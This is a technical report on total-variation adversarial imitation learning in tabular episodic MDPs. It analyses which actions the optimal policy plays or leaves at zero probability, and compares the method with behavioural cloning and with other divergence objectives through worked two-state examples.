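# Total-variation matching in imitation learning: which actions the optimal policy plays and which it leaves at zero probability

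## Occupancy measures, demonstrations and the total-variation objective

Imitation learning is the problem of learning how to act from recorded examples of an expert's behaviour, without observing the expert's reward. A typical case is a simulated robot that learns to hop from recordings of a controller that already hops. One family of methods copies the expert's action in each state. Another looks for a policy whose overall distribution of states and actions resembles the one in the recordings. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) analyses a method from the second family called total-variation adversarial imitation learning (TV-AIL). It measures the resemblance in total variation, a standard distance between probability distributions. This report describes what an exact optimum of TV-AIL does in each state, and in particular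 when it plays actions the expert never showed.

### The decision problem and its occupancy measure

A tabular episodic Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A and a fixed horizon of H steps. Each episode starts in a state drawn from a distribution ρ. At each step h, the agent observes its state s, takes an action a, earns a reward r_h(s,a) between 0 and 1, and moves to state s′ with probability P_h(s′|s,a).

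A policy assigns a probability π_h(a|s) to each action a in each state s at step h. These probabilities may change from step to step, so the same state at step 1 and at step 5 counts as two separate decisions, each with its own data.

The occupancy measure d_h(s,a) is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step h. Summing over actions gives the state occupancy d_h(s), so that d_h(s,a) = d_h(s) · π_h(a|s). At the first step d_1(s) = ρ(s), and from then on the flow equation links each step to the next:

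d_{h+1}(s′) = Σ_{s,a} d_h(s,a) · P_h(s′|s,a)

Each state–action pair passes its probability on to the states it leads to, and the occupancy of s′ is whatever arrives there.

A small example has two states, L and R, two actions, and H = 2. The action "stay" keeps the current state and "cross" moves to the other state, both deterministically. Episodes start in L or R with probability 0.5 each. At step 1, the policy in L stays with probability 0.8 and crosses with probability 0.2, and in R it always stays. Then d_1(L,stay) = 0.4, d_1(L,cross) = 0.1 and d_1(R,stay) = 0.5. By the flow equation, d_2(L) = 0.4 and d_2(R) = 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Crossing at step 1 therefore moves 0.1 of the probability from L to R at step 2, and many of the results about TV-AIL depend on this link between steps.

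Expected total reward is the sum of d_h(s,a) · r_h(s,a) over all steps, states and actions. Two policies with equal occupancies therefore have the same expected total reward under every reward function, which is the reason to match occupancies when the reward is unknown. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses a theorem of Syed and colleagues for discounted infinite-horizon problems. It states that each valid occupancy measure corresponds to one policy, whose probability of taking an action in a state is the occupancy of the state-action pair divided by the occupancy of the state. This division requires the state's occupancy to be above zero. In a state that the policy never reaches, any choice of actions leaves the occupancies unchanged, so an objective that depends only on occupancies cannot determine that choice.

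### Demonstrations and two ways to use them

The learner receives N demonstrations, each a full episode of the expert's states and actions. The empirical expert occupancy, d̂_h(s,a), is the fraction of the N demonstrations in which the expert is in state s and takes action a at step h. Unless stated otherwise, the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state at a given step.

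Behavioural cloning (BC) turns these counts into a policy. In a state that the demonstrations visit at step h, the policy plays each action with its observed frequency there, and elsewhere it picks uniformly at random. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a deterministic expert, BC loses at most on the order of |S|H²/N in expected total reward. It also proves that no method using only the demonstrations can improve on this order in the worst case. The bound grows with the square of H because one wrong guess in an unvisited state can take the learner away from the data for the rest of the episode.

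TV-AIL compares joint probabilities instead of conditional ones. It chooses the policy that minimises

Σ_h Σ_{s,a} |d_h(s,a) − d̂_h(s,a)|

Evaluating this sum for a candidate policy requires the policy's occupancy, which depends on the transition probabilities. Xu and colleagues assume that the learner knows these probabilities and the initial distribution exactly, a setting that Rajaraman and colleagues call "known-transition". If the learner does not know the transitions but can practise in the environment, it can estimate its own occupancy from trial episodes. The analysis here assumes known transitions, so that an odd choice of action comes from the objective and not from a poor model of the environment.

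We again use the two-state example, now with an expert that always stays. Of ten demonstrations, four happen to start in L and six in R. The table compares the counts with the expert's true occupancy and with the policy from the illustration, which always stays at step 2. It omits pairs with zero in every column.

| Step | State and action | Expert | Demonstrations | Policy that sometimes crosses |
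|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L, stay | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | L, cross | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | R, stay | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | L, stay | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | R, stay | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| | Sum of differences from the demonstrations | 0.4 | | 0.2 |

BC stays everywhere and reproduces the expert perfectly. TV-AIL chooses the crossing policy, because it scores 0.2 and the expert's own policy scores 0.4. No policy can score below 0.2, because episodes start evenly split whatever the learner does, so step 1 contributes at least that much. To add nothing at step 2, the policy must move exactly a tenth of the probability from L to R, and any crossing out of R would raise the score at step 1. The policy in the last column is therefore the only minimiser. It plays an action that the expert never takes, in a state where four demonstrations show the correct action.

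### The factor of two

*Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021) defines the total-variation distance between two distributions p and q as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The difference is largest for the event containing every outcome where p exceeds q. Since both distributions sum to 1, p's total excess over q on those outcomes equals its total shortfall on the rest, so the sum of absolute differences is twice the total-variation distance. At step 1 in the table, the expert and the demonstrations have a summed difference of 0.2 and a total-variation distance of 0.1.

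*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) puts a factor of one-half in front of the sum, while Xu and colleagues omit it but still call the result total variation. The factor changes the constants in error bounds but not which policies are optimal. In this report, "TV objective" always means the sum without the one-half.

### Why the method is adversarial

For any number x, |x| is the largest value of c·x over all c between −1 and 1. Applying this to every term of the TV objective turns it into a game:

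min over policies, max over costs c_h(s,a) in [−1,1], of Σ_h Σ_{s,a} c_h(s,a) · (d_h(s,a) − d̂_h(s,a))

An opponent sets a cost for each state–action pair at each step, and the learner tries to keep its expected cost low relative to the average cost of the demonstrations. The opponent's best reply is to set the cost to 1 where the learner's occupancy exceeds the empirical one, to −1 where it falls short, and to any allowed value where the two are equal. When the costs are fixed, the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games*, derive the same game for a learner that matches the expert's true occupancy, and show that its value doesn't depend on who moves first. This is because the payoff is linear in both the costs and the occupancies, and the occupancies that policies can achieve form a convex set.

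In the two-state problem, the opponent can choose costs that make every policy's expected cost exceed the demonstrations' average by at least 0.2. At step 1 it assigns a cost of 1 to both actions in L, −1 to staying in R and 1 to crossing out of R. At step 2 all costs are zero. Any policy then has an expected cost of at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while the demonstrations average 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Always staying is also a best response to these costs, but it scores 0.4 on the TV objective because the opponent could switch to costs that widen the gap. An optimal policy must minimize the largest gap over all cost tables, and a best response to the opponent's final costs need not do so.

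The game appeared before its current name, in the apprenticeship learning of Abbeel and Ng (2004), where the opponent's costs are weighted combinations of hand-chosen features and the length of the weight vector is limited. Syed and Schapire (2007) and Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) used weighted averages of such features instead. Ho and Ermon showed that these methods and their own, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), are all forms of occupancy matching, in which the restriction or penalty on the costs determines the distance. They also pointed out that if no cost in a narrow class explains the expert's behaviour, the learner can do well against the whole class and still fail to imitate. GAIL uses a neural network as the opponent, and its distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. TV-AIL allows every cost table with entries between −1 and 1. Ramponi and colleagues knew of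 no practical method based on total variation, although Xu and colleagues had already run one on a simulated hopping robot. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats adversarial imitation as one way of matching occupancies, and the choice of distance as central.

### Two kinds of unseen action

An action is unseen if it never appears in the demonstrations for a given state and step. Unseen actions fall into two cases that differ in what can be inferred from the data and in how they enter the objective.

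Sometimes the demonstrations visit the state but show another action there, as with crossing in L. If the expert is deterministic, the learner can be certain that the unseen action is not the expert's. If the expert is random, the action may just not have come up yet. In other cases no demonstration reaches the state at that step, so every action there is unseen, including the one the expert would take. If all ten demonstrations had started in R, the learner would have no record of what the expert does in L. The TV objective at step 1 would not favour either action, because if the learner stays in L with probability x, the two terms for L add up to 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 for every x. Only the effect on later steps could favour one action over another.

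Ho and Ermon warned that exact matching "will force the learned policy to never visit these unseen state-action pairs". Their remark applies to a learner whose occupancies must equal the empirical ones, which is often impossible with a finite sample. In the two-state problem, for example, no policy can start in L with probability 0.4. TV-AIL selects the nearest achievable occupancy, which can include unseen pairs.

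### What the standard bound covers

The usual measure of success is the imitation gap, the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's, as in *Of Moments and Matching* (2021). Xu and colleagues call the standard argument for bounding this gap "reduction and estimation". Here, the estimation error is the sum of the absolute differences between the expert's true occupancy and the empirical one over all steps.

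1. Rewards are at most 1, so the gap is no larger than the summed difference between the expert's occupancy and the learner's.
2. By the triangle inequality, that difference is at most the estimation error plus the learner's score on the TV objective.
3. The expert's policy is itself a candidate, and its score is exactly the estimation error. The learner has the lowest score of all policies, so its score is no higher.

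The gap is therefore at most twice the estimation error. A deterministic expert uses only one action per state, so at each step the counts estimate a distribution over at most |S| pairs, with an expected error of order √(|S|/N). Summing over the steps gives an expected gap of order H√(|S|/N), and never more than H, the largest total reward. The factor of two is unnecessary. Positive and negative differences cancel at each step, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the gap is at most half the summed difference, and therefore at most the estimation error. In the two-state problem the estimation error is 0.4 and the standard bound is 0.8. The least favourable reward is 1 for staying in L and 0 otherwise. With this reward the expert earns 1.0 and the learner 0.8, a gap of 0.2.

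How tight the bound is depends on the problem. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) constructs a two-state problem in which matching the empirical occupancy loses on the order of H/√N with constant probability. The mechanism is the same as in the table, but over a long episode. Chance shifts the counts by about 1/√N, the learner takes a wrong action early on to match them, and because it can't leave either state afterwards, that action reduces its reward at every remaining step. The bound can also be very loose. When Xu and colleagues ran TV-AIL on a problem with 20 states, 1,000 steps and a single demonstration, the estimation error was 1,894.74, which makes the bound useless, and the measured gap was 0.71.

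Neither result determines what the optimal policy does in a particular state, because the bound limits only a total over all states and steps. In the two-state problem, the unique optimal policy chooses to stay in L at step 1 with probability exactly 0.8. Suppose instead that "cross" also left the state unchanged. The ten demonstrations, the estimation error of 0.4 and the bound of 0.8 would not change, but an optimal policy could then choose to stay with any probability from 0.8 to 1.

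## Several demonstrated actions in a state, and an expert who acts at random

An expert who acts at random can show two or more actions in the same state at the same step. Random policies are common in practice because they can represent behaviour with several modes, as Foster, Block and Misra point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). Xu and colleagues assume a deterministic expert, so their theorems do not cover such a state. The TV objective is simple enough that we can work out directly which actions the optimal policy plays there.

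### The rule for one state

Take a state at the last step, where the choice of action affects nothing later. The learner's earlier choices have fixed its probability m > 0 of being there. The demonstrations give mass c_i to action i, with c_i = 0 for an unseen action. These masses add up to C, the fraction of the demonstrations that visit the state at that step. If the policy plays action i with probability x_i, the state contributes this amount to the TV objective:

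Σ_i |m·x_i − c_i|

The differences inside the bars add up to m − C under every policy, because the x_i sum to 1. By the triangle inequality the contribution is therefore at least |m − C|, and it reaches that value exactly when no difference is positive while another is negative. This gives the full set of optimal policies:

- If m ≤ C, a policy is optimal exactly when m·x_i ≤ c_i for every action.
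- If m ≥ C, a policy is optimal exactly when m·x_i ≥ c_i for every action.

When m is below C, the learner has too little probability to match all the counts, and it must not exceed any of them. An unseen action has a count of zero, so it gets probability zero. When m is above C, the learner must match every count in full, so each demonstrated action gets at least c_i/m. The learner may spread the remaining probability, 1 − C/m, over any actions, including unseen ones. When m = C, the policy must be x_i = c_i/C.

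With a single demonstrated action of mass c, the rule reduces to playing it with certainty if m ≤ c and with any probability from c/m to 1 otherwise, so that action always keeps a positive probability. With several demonstrated actions, the learner can give action i zero probability exactly when the masses of the other demonstrated actions sum to at least m, that is, when m ≤ C − c_i. Otherwise c_i > C − m, meaning the action's mass is larger than the amount by which the demonstrations over-represent the state, and the action must get positive probability.

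The BC policy, x_i = c_i/C, satisfies the rule for every m, so copying the observed frequencies is always optimal at the last step, though often not uniquely so. The same holds at an earlier step if all actions in the state have the same transition probabilities. Copying may not be optimal when actions lead to different states, as in the two-state problem where TV-AIL had to cross.

### Three samples with the same m

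Suppose episodes last one step and start in one of two states, each with probability 0.5, so m = 0.5. The table gives three possible outcomes of ten demonstrations for one of these states. The demonstrations show actions A and B there, and other actions are available.

| Mass of A, B | C | Optimal probability of A | Optimal probability of B | Unseen actions, in total | BC plays A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
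| 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| 0.5, 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.56, 0.44 |

The first two samples give the same ranges for A and B but differ in how much probability the learner can put on unseen actions. With masses 0.3 and 0.1, the learner can play A with probability 0.6, B with 0.2 and an unseen action with the remaining 0.2. With masses 0.4 and 0.2, the probabilities of A and B must add to 1.

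In the third sample, nine of the ten demonstrations start in this state and four of them show B. The learner may still ignore B. If it always plays A, it matches A's mass of 0.5 and misses B's 0.4, for a score of 0.4. Playing A with probability 0.2 and B with 0.8 also scores 0.4. The learner cannot drop A without worsening its score, because it would then put mass 0.5 on B, which is more than B's demonstrated 0.4.

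A sample this lopsided is rare with ten demonstrations, because nine or more of them start in a given state only about 1% of the time. It is common with two, because both start in a given state a quarter of the time. If those two then show different actions, each action has mass 0.5 and the learner may drop either. As N grows, the typical sampling error in C shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the learner risks dropping only actions with a mass of that order or less.

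### Actions that the sample misses

An expert who acts at random also leaves gaps in the data. If the expert takes an action with probability p, that action is missing from n independent visits to the state with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.3 and n = 3, this probability is 0.343. It falls below 5% after nine visits when p = 0.3, but only after 59 when p = 0.05.

In a problem with a single state, every demonstration and the learner visit that state, so m = C = 1. The only optimal policy then matches the observed action frequencies. TV-AIL and BC therefore coincide, and both give zero probability to any action that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. Suppose the expert plays A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and three demonstrations all show A. The expert's policy has a TV loss of 0.6, while always playing A has a loss of zero. By contrast, a deterministic expert's action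 is always among the optimal choices at the last step.

With more states, the outcome depends on the sample. If the demonstrations over-represent a state, any action that the expert takes there but the demonstrations miss gets zero probability. If they under-represent the state, some of the surplus probability may go to the missed action, but the objective doesn't favor it over an action the expert never takes.

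### When a missed action costs reward

In the example with three demonstrations of A, the expert's expected reward is 0.7·r_A + 0.3·r_B and the learner's is r_A, so the expert's exceeds the learner's by 0.3·(r_B − r_A). The learner does worse than the expert only if B has the higher reward. It does equally well if the two rewards are equal, and better if A's is higher.

An optimal expert randomises only between actions with the same expected total reward from that point on. The learner can therefore leave some of them out without losing expected reward, provided it also acts well afterwards.

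Suppose B is the better action, giving a reward of 1, while A gives 0. Three demonstrations contain B zero, one, two or three times with probabilities 0.343, 0.441, 0.189 and 0.027. Copying the observed frequencies gives an average reward of 0.3, the same as the expert's, so in this problem the losses and gains relative to the expert cancel on average.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that much of this cancellation still occurs in longer problems. For a random expert, BC's expected gap is at most of order |S|H²·log(N)/N, whatever the number of actions. Their proof pairs the learner's random choices with the expert's so that the expected loss is zero as long as the learner visits only states in the data. The remaining loss comes from episodes that reach other states, which happens with probability of order |S|H·log(N)/N. They could not prove this bound through total variation, because the distance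 between observed and true action frequencies shrinks no faster than √(|A|/N), even with one state.

When the expert acts at random, the estimation error in the standard bound for TV-AIL can be of order H√(|S||A|/N) instead of H√(|S|/N), because the expert can use all |S||A| state–action pairs.

TV-AIL also lacks the cancellation wherever more than one policy is optimal. With masses 0.5 and 0.4 in the table, and again a reward of 1 for B and 0 for A, the optimal policies collect anything from 0 to 0.4 in that state, while BC collects 0.22. An implementation that broke ties by dropping the rarer action would systematically lose reward if that action were the better one.

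Foster and colleagues measure how much the expert's choices matter with a variance. Let Q be the expected total reward from taking an action and following the expert afterwards, and V its average over the expert's own choice of action. Their variance σ² is the expected value of (V − Q)² along the expert's episodes, summed over the steps. In the one-state example it is 0.7·0.3² + 0.3·0.7² = 0.21 when B pays 1 and A pays 0, and zero when they pay the same. With n demonstrations and a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's, BC trained by maximum likelihood has a gap of order

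√(σ²·log|Π|/n) + R·log(n)·log|Π|/n

with high probability, where R is the largest total reward. If the expert's random choices do not affect its reward, only the faster second term remains. Foster and colleagues also prove that, in general, no algorithm can avoid the dependence on σ² in the first term. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) adds the condition that matters here: that paper describes the slow rate as inevitable if the expert may be suboptimal.

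The slow rate is compatible with the result of Rajaraman and colleagues because the two results describe different quantities. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the 1/N result for random experts limits the expected gap, while the other results they compare hold with high probability. In the one-state example, the average gap is zero for every n, but the gap in a single sample has a standard deviation of √(0.21/n), which is 0.26 for three demonstrations.

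Expert randomness can hurt BC even when all the expert's actions are optimal. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) tests this on a grid where the expert moves right or down, and both moves are optimal except at the borders. With little data, BC's reward falls as the expert becomes more random. A likely cause is that a more random expert spreads the same number of demonstrations over more cells, leaving fewer examples in each. Missing one of two equally good moves cannot explain the drop.

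### Several good actions when mistakes are permanent

Xu and colleagues prove that TV-AIL follows the expert at every step but the last in problems where any other action leads to bad states the learner cannot escape. They remark, without giving the analysis, that the result extends to problems with several good actions and an expert who randomises over them, "as long as the reward function is state-dependent". To test this, we call an action good if it keeps the learner among the good states and can lead to each of them, and we assume that every other action leads to a bad state.

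TV-AIL still avoids the bad states. Suppose an optimal policy played a wrong action in a good state that it reaches before the last step. At the latest step where this happens, we can move a small amount of occupancy, δ, from the wrong action to a good one.

1. At that step the score cannot rise. The wrong action is unseen, so its term falls by δ, and the good action's term rises by at most δ.
2. At later steps, the shift moves occupancy from bad states, where the demonstrations have none, to good ones. The score again cannot rise.
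3. At the last step the score falls. The learner's total probability of being in good states was below 1, while the demonstrations' is exactly 1. In at least one good state, then, m < C. With the last action chosen optimally, that state contributes C − m, which shrinks as m grows.

The original policy was therefore not optimal. This argument does not use the reward, which is needed only to convert the result into an imitation gap. If the reward is 1 in every good state and 0 in every bad state, the gap is zero even if the learner picks a wrong action at the last step.

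If the reward depends on the action, the gap can be large. Suppose there are 19 good states, each equally likely at every step, and two good actions with identical transitions, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The expert always takes the rewarded action. After a single demonstration, 18 of the 19 states are unvisited at each step, and in those states both good actions give the same TV-AIL loss. Over 1,000 steps, the TV-AIL policy could collect about 947 less reward than the expert.

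A reward that depends only on the state is still not enough if good states give different rewards and good actions can steer between them. In a version of the earlier two-state problem, L gives a reward of 1 per step, R gives 0, and every good action in R stays there. If only four of ten demonstrations start in L, TV-AIL again moves 0.1 of the probability to R at step 1, and it loses 0.1 in reward at each of the remaining H − 1 steps. If six start in L, it cannot move probability from R back to L, so nothing offsets the loss. Averaged over samples of ten, the gap is about 0.06·(H − 1). Strictly, each good action must be able to reach both states, but adding a chance of switching far below 1/H changes these figures little.

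The gap in this example grows with the horizon, so the remark needs a stronger condition. It holds if all good states give the same reward. It also holds if all good actions in a state have the same transitions, because the learner's state occupancies then equal the expert's at every step.

### What the recent variance bounds measure

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give bounds that depend on randomness explicitly. Their algorithm learns the transitions by practising in the environment, while an opponent picks rewards from a given class. They scale rewards so that no episode earns more than 1 in total. To bring the gap below ε for every reward in the class, the algorithm needs a number of demonstrations of order

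VaR_E·log(N_R)/ε² + log(N_R)/ε

up to further logarithmic factors. Here N_R measures the size of the reward class, and VaR_E is the variance of the expert's total reward per episode, under whichever reward in the class makes it largest. "Second-order" refers to this use of a variance.

VaR_E includes randomness from the starting state as well as from the expert's actions. In the original two-state problem, suppose the reward is 1/H per step in L and zero in R. The expert always stays where it starts, so its return is either 1 or 0 and has a variance of 0.25, even though it never acts at random. Foster and colleagues' variance is zero here, and they show that for any one reward function it is at most the variance of the total reward.

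The two measures can also differ in a single state when the expert acts at random. If A and B have the same true reward, Foster and colleagues' variance is zero. VaR_E is still at least 0.21 if the class contains a reward function that assigns 1 to B and 0 to A.

The difference matters most for a deterministic expert in a random environment. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the number of demonstrations needed grows as 1/ε for BC and as 1/ε² for their own method. They explain that BC only has to match actions, while adversarial imitation has to match occupancies, which are estimated with noise because the transitions are random. Noise in the starting states had the same effect in the two-state problem. If both the expert and the environment are deterministic, VaR_E is zero and their method also needs only on the order of 1/ε demonstrations.

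Their grid experiment also varied the environment, not the expert. Using one demonstration on a 9×9 grid, they raised the probability that a move goes as intended from 0.45 to 0.75. Both BC and an imitator trained online improved, and the online imitator performed better throughout.

Their summary of earlier work wrongly lists TV-AIL as covering experts who act at random and the result of Rajaraman and colleagues as not covering them. In the original papers, the reverse is true. Zhou and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, list the Rajaraman result correctly.

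Zhou and colleagues obtain an error of order 1/N from the demonstrations even with a random expert, but for a different objective. They bound the gap in an objective with a quadratic penalty on the opponent's rewards and a penalty on the policy's divergence from a reference policy. The result therefore does not conflict with the lower bound for the ordinary gap. They report that *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar rate for the divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole episodes. If their reference policy is uniform, every action keeps a positive probability, including those that the sample missed and those that the expert would never take.

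## The same state under other distances between distributions

In a given state, a whole range of policies often minimises the TV objective. To see how much of this freedom comes from total variation itself, we solve one state again under four other objectives. We use state L of the two-state problem at the last step, where the action has no later effect. The learner is in L with probability m = 0.5, and the demonstrations give "stay" a mass of c = 0.4 and never show "cross". If the learner stays with probability x, every x from 0.8 to 1 minimises the TV objective.

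### Four other objectives

The squared Euclidean distance adds up the squares of the differences, so L contributes (mx − c)² + m²(1 − x)². The derivative is zero where mx − c = m(1 − x), which gives

x = (m + c)/(2m) = 0.9

The learner has a surplus of 0.1 in L. Splitting it equally between the two actions minimizes the sum of squares, so the optimal learner plays the unseen action 10% of the time. With ten actions, each would receive a tenth of the surplus, and the learner would play the unseen ones 18% of the time in total. If c is larger than m, there is no surplus and x = 1.

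The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, Σ p·log(p/q), is not symmetric, so it gives two objectives. In the divergence from the expert's data to the learner, an unseen action contributes nothing and L contributes c·log(c/(mx)). This term falls as x rises, so x = 1 is the only optimum. In the divergence from the learner to the data, an unseen action puts a zero in the denominator. Any x below 1 therefore makes the divergence infinite, and x = 1 is again the only optimum.

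Xu and colleagues define the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, GAIL's distance, as the sum of the KL divergences from each distribution to the average of the two. The contribution of L is

mx·log(2mx/(mx + c)) + c·log(2c/(mx + c)) + m(1 − x)·log 2

Its derivative with respect to x simplifies to m·log(mx/(mx + c)), which is negative for every x because c is positive, so the only optimum is x = 1.

Suppose that all ten demonstrations start in R, so that c = 0 in L. The Euclidean formula gives x = 0.5, the uniform policy. The JS derivative becomes m·log 1 = 0, so every x is equally good, as under total variation. The KL divergence from data to learner has no term for L. The KL divergence from learner to data is infinite for every policy, because half of all episodes start in L, where there are no data, so it cannot rank policies even in R.

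| Objective | Optimal x with c = 0.4 | Optimal x with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.8 to 1 | any |
| Squared Euclidean | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1 | any |
| KL, data to learner | 1 | any |
| KL, learner to data | 1 | none: every score is infinite |

If staying in L earns a reward of 1 and crossing earns 0, the learner with c = 0.4 loses up to 0.1 under total variation, exactly 0.05 under the squared Euclidean distance and nothing under the other three.

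### Why total variation leaves a tie in a visited state

Total variation, JS and both KL divergences are f-divergences, which have the form Σ q·f(p/q), where p is the expert's occupancy, q is the learner's, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) proves that such a sum is at least Q·f(P/Q), where P and Q are the totals of p and q. For the actions in one state at the last step, Q is m and P is the total demonstrated mass C. The policy can't change either total, so the sum over these actions is at least m·f(C/m) for every policy.

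Copying the observed frequencies makes all the ratios equal and so reaches this minimum. If f is strictly convex, as it is for JS and both KL divergences, no other policy reaches it. For total variation, f(u) = ½|u − 1| is two straight lines that meet at u = 1, so any policy whose ratios all lie on the same side of 1 also reaches the minimum. This restates the rule from the previous section. In a state without data, every ratio is zero under every policy, so all policies tie even when f is strictly convex, provided f(0) is finite. The result does not apply to the squared Euclidean distance, which depends on differences rather than ratios.

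The same reasoning applies when the expert acts at random. In the earlier sample, with masses of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B and m = 0.5, an optimal TV-AIL policy may never play B. Under JS and both KL divergences, the optimal policy must play A and B at their observed frequencies, 0.56 and 0.44. Minimizing the squared Euclidean distance subtracts 0.2 from each mass, which leaves 0.3 and 0.2, or probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

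JS agrees with BC here only because the choice has no later effect. At step 1, where TV-AIL crosses 20% of the time, the choice also affects every later step. We can work out what JS does there from the rate at which its objective grows as the learner adds probability to a pair. For a pair with occupancy d and demonstrated mass c, this rate is log(2d/(d + c)). If the learner always stays, the rate is 0.105 for staying in L, −0.095 for staying in R and log 2 = 0.693 for crossing. Compared with staying, crossing at step 1 therefore increases the rate by 0.588 at that step and reduces it by 0.201 at each later step, so crossing lowers the objective only if at least three steps follow.

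In a long enough episode, the policy that minimizes JS can play an action that the data rule out, as the policy that minimizes total variation does. In the original two-step problem, the JS policy always stays. With four steps, it crosses about 0.4% of the time at step 1, and with 100 steps, about 19%. The policy that minimizes the KL divergence from data to learner also starts to cross at four steps, while the one that minimizes the KL divergence from learner to data never crosses. The policy that minimizes the squared Euclidean distance crosses 14% of the time at step 1 of the two-step problem.

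### The argument that the methods should behave alike

Xu and colleagues prove their results for total variation and expect them to extend to the other methods. They use the fact that any two norms on a finite-dimensional space bound each other up to constants to link total variation to the method of Abbeel and Ng, which they describe as using the Euclidean norm, and to that of Syed and Schapire, which they describe as using the largest single difference. They link it to GAIL through Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by the square root of a KL divergence. They conclude that the methods "should have similar algorithm properties" and omit the general analysis, but report comparable results for all of them on their test problem.

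For the link to GAIL, they cite *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020), which uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if the JS divergence between the expert's and the learner's occupancies is at most ε, the imitation gap is at most of order √ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The same holds for the KL divergence in either direction. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a similar bound for GAIL. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses the relation to justify minimising divergences in general, since doing so minimises a bound on the loss of reward. In all these results, a small divergence implies a small gap, but none of them identifies the policy that minimises the divergence.

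The two-state problem shows how much room the inequalities leave. Let T be the TV objective at one step and J the JS divergence as Xu and colleagues define it. Then

T²/4 ≤ J ≤ T·log 2

The left side is Pinsker's inequality, and the right side follows from the convexity of J. At the last step, counting both L and R, every x from 0.8 to 1 gives T = 0.2, so J must lie between 0.010 and 0.139. J is 0.010 at x = 1 and 0.074 at x = 0.8, so the JS divergence is about seven times larger for the second policy, although both have the same total variation.

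Suppose two objectives F and G satisfy a·F ≤ G ≤ b·F for every policy, where a and b are positive constants. Then a policy that minimises G has a value of F at most b/a times the minimum of F. If that minimum is zero, which happens when some policy reproduces the empirical occupancy exactly, the two objectives have the same minimisers. With a finite sample the minimum is usually positive, and the bound then allows the two objectives to have different minimisers.

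For the Euclidean norm at one step, the factor is the square root of the number of state–action pairs. The two-state problem has four pairs, so the factor is 2 and the guarantee allows a TV score of up to 0.4, which means any x from 0.6 up. With 20 states and two actions, the factor is 6.3. Pinsker's inequality gives a weaker guarantee for the two-state problem, where a minimiser of J could have a TV score of up to 0.74, or x as low as 0.26. The JS optimum is x = 1, but the inequality alone does not prove that.

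An objective based on the largest single difference can make policies that play unseen actions optimal. Episodes start in R half the time, while demonstrations start there 60% of the time, so every policy has a difference of at least 0.1. Any behaviour in L that keeps the differences there to 0.1 or less is therefore optimal. With two actions, this again means x from 0.8 to 1. With a third action, staying with probability 0.6 and playing each unseen action with probability 0.2 is also optimal, although the TV score is then 0.4, twice the minimum.

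### Which results carry over

Some of what Xu and colleagues expect is still true, but for a different reason. The previous section's proof that TV-AIL avoids inescapable bad states relies on no pair having a higher marginal cost than an unseen one. JS shares this property because its marginal cost is log 2 for an unseen pair and lower for every demonstrated pair. The KL divergence from data to learner has it too, with a marginal cost of zero for unseen pairs and a negative one for demonstrated pairs. A learner that minimizes either divergence therefore follows the expert in such problems at every step but the last.

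The squared Euclidean distance does not have this property, because an unseen pair with little probability costs almost nothing. Consider two good states, each equally likely at the start and after every expert action, and a wrong action that leads permanently to a bad state. Each state has two actions and episodes last two steps. Two demonstrations both start in the first good state, and at step 2 one is in each. TV-AIL plays the expert's action in the second good state at step 1, although no demonstration starts there. If the learner plays that action with probability x, the part of the squared Euclidean score that depends on x is

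¼(x² + (1 − x)²) + ¼(1 − x)²

The first term comes from step 1 and the second from step 2. The minimum is at x = 2/3, so the learner takes the irreversible wrong action a third of the time. If we sum the two steps' Euclidean distances without squaring them, the optimum returns to x = 1. Squaring the norm can therefore change whether the optimal policy plays a wrong action.

### Total variation in the divergence view of imitation

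Two 2019 papers that made it common to describe imitation learning as minimising a divergence treat total variation only in passing. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) list the objectives of several methods in a common form. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) minimises the KL divergence from learner to expert, and their own variant, FAIRL, minimises the KL divergence from expert to learner. Their list includes total variation only implicitly, under a general entry for symmetric f-divergences.

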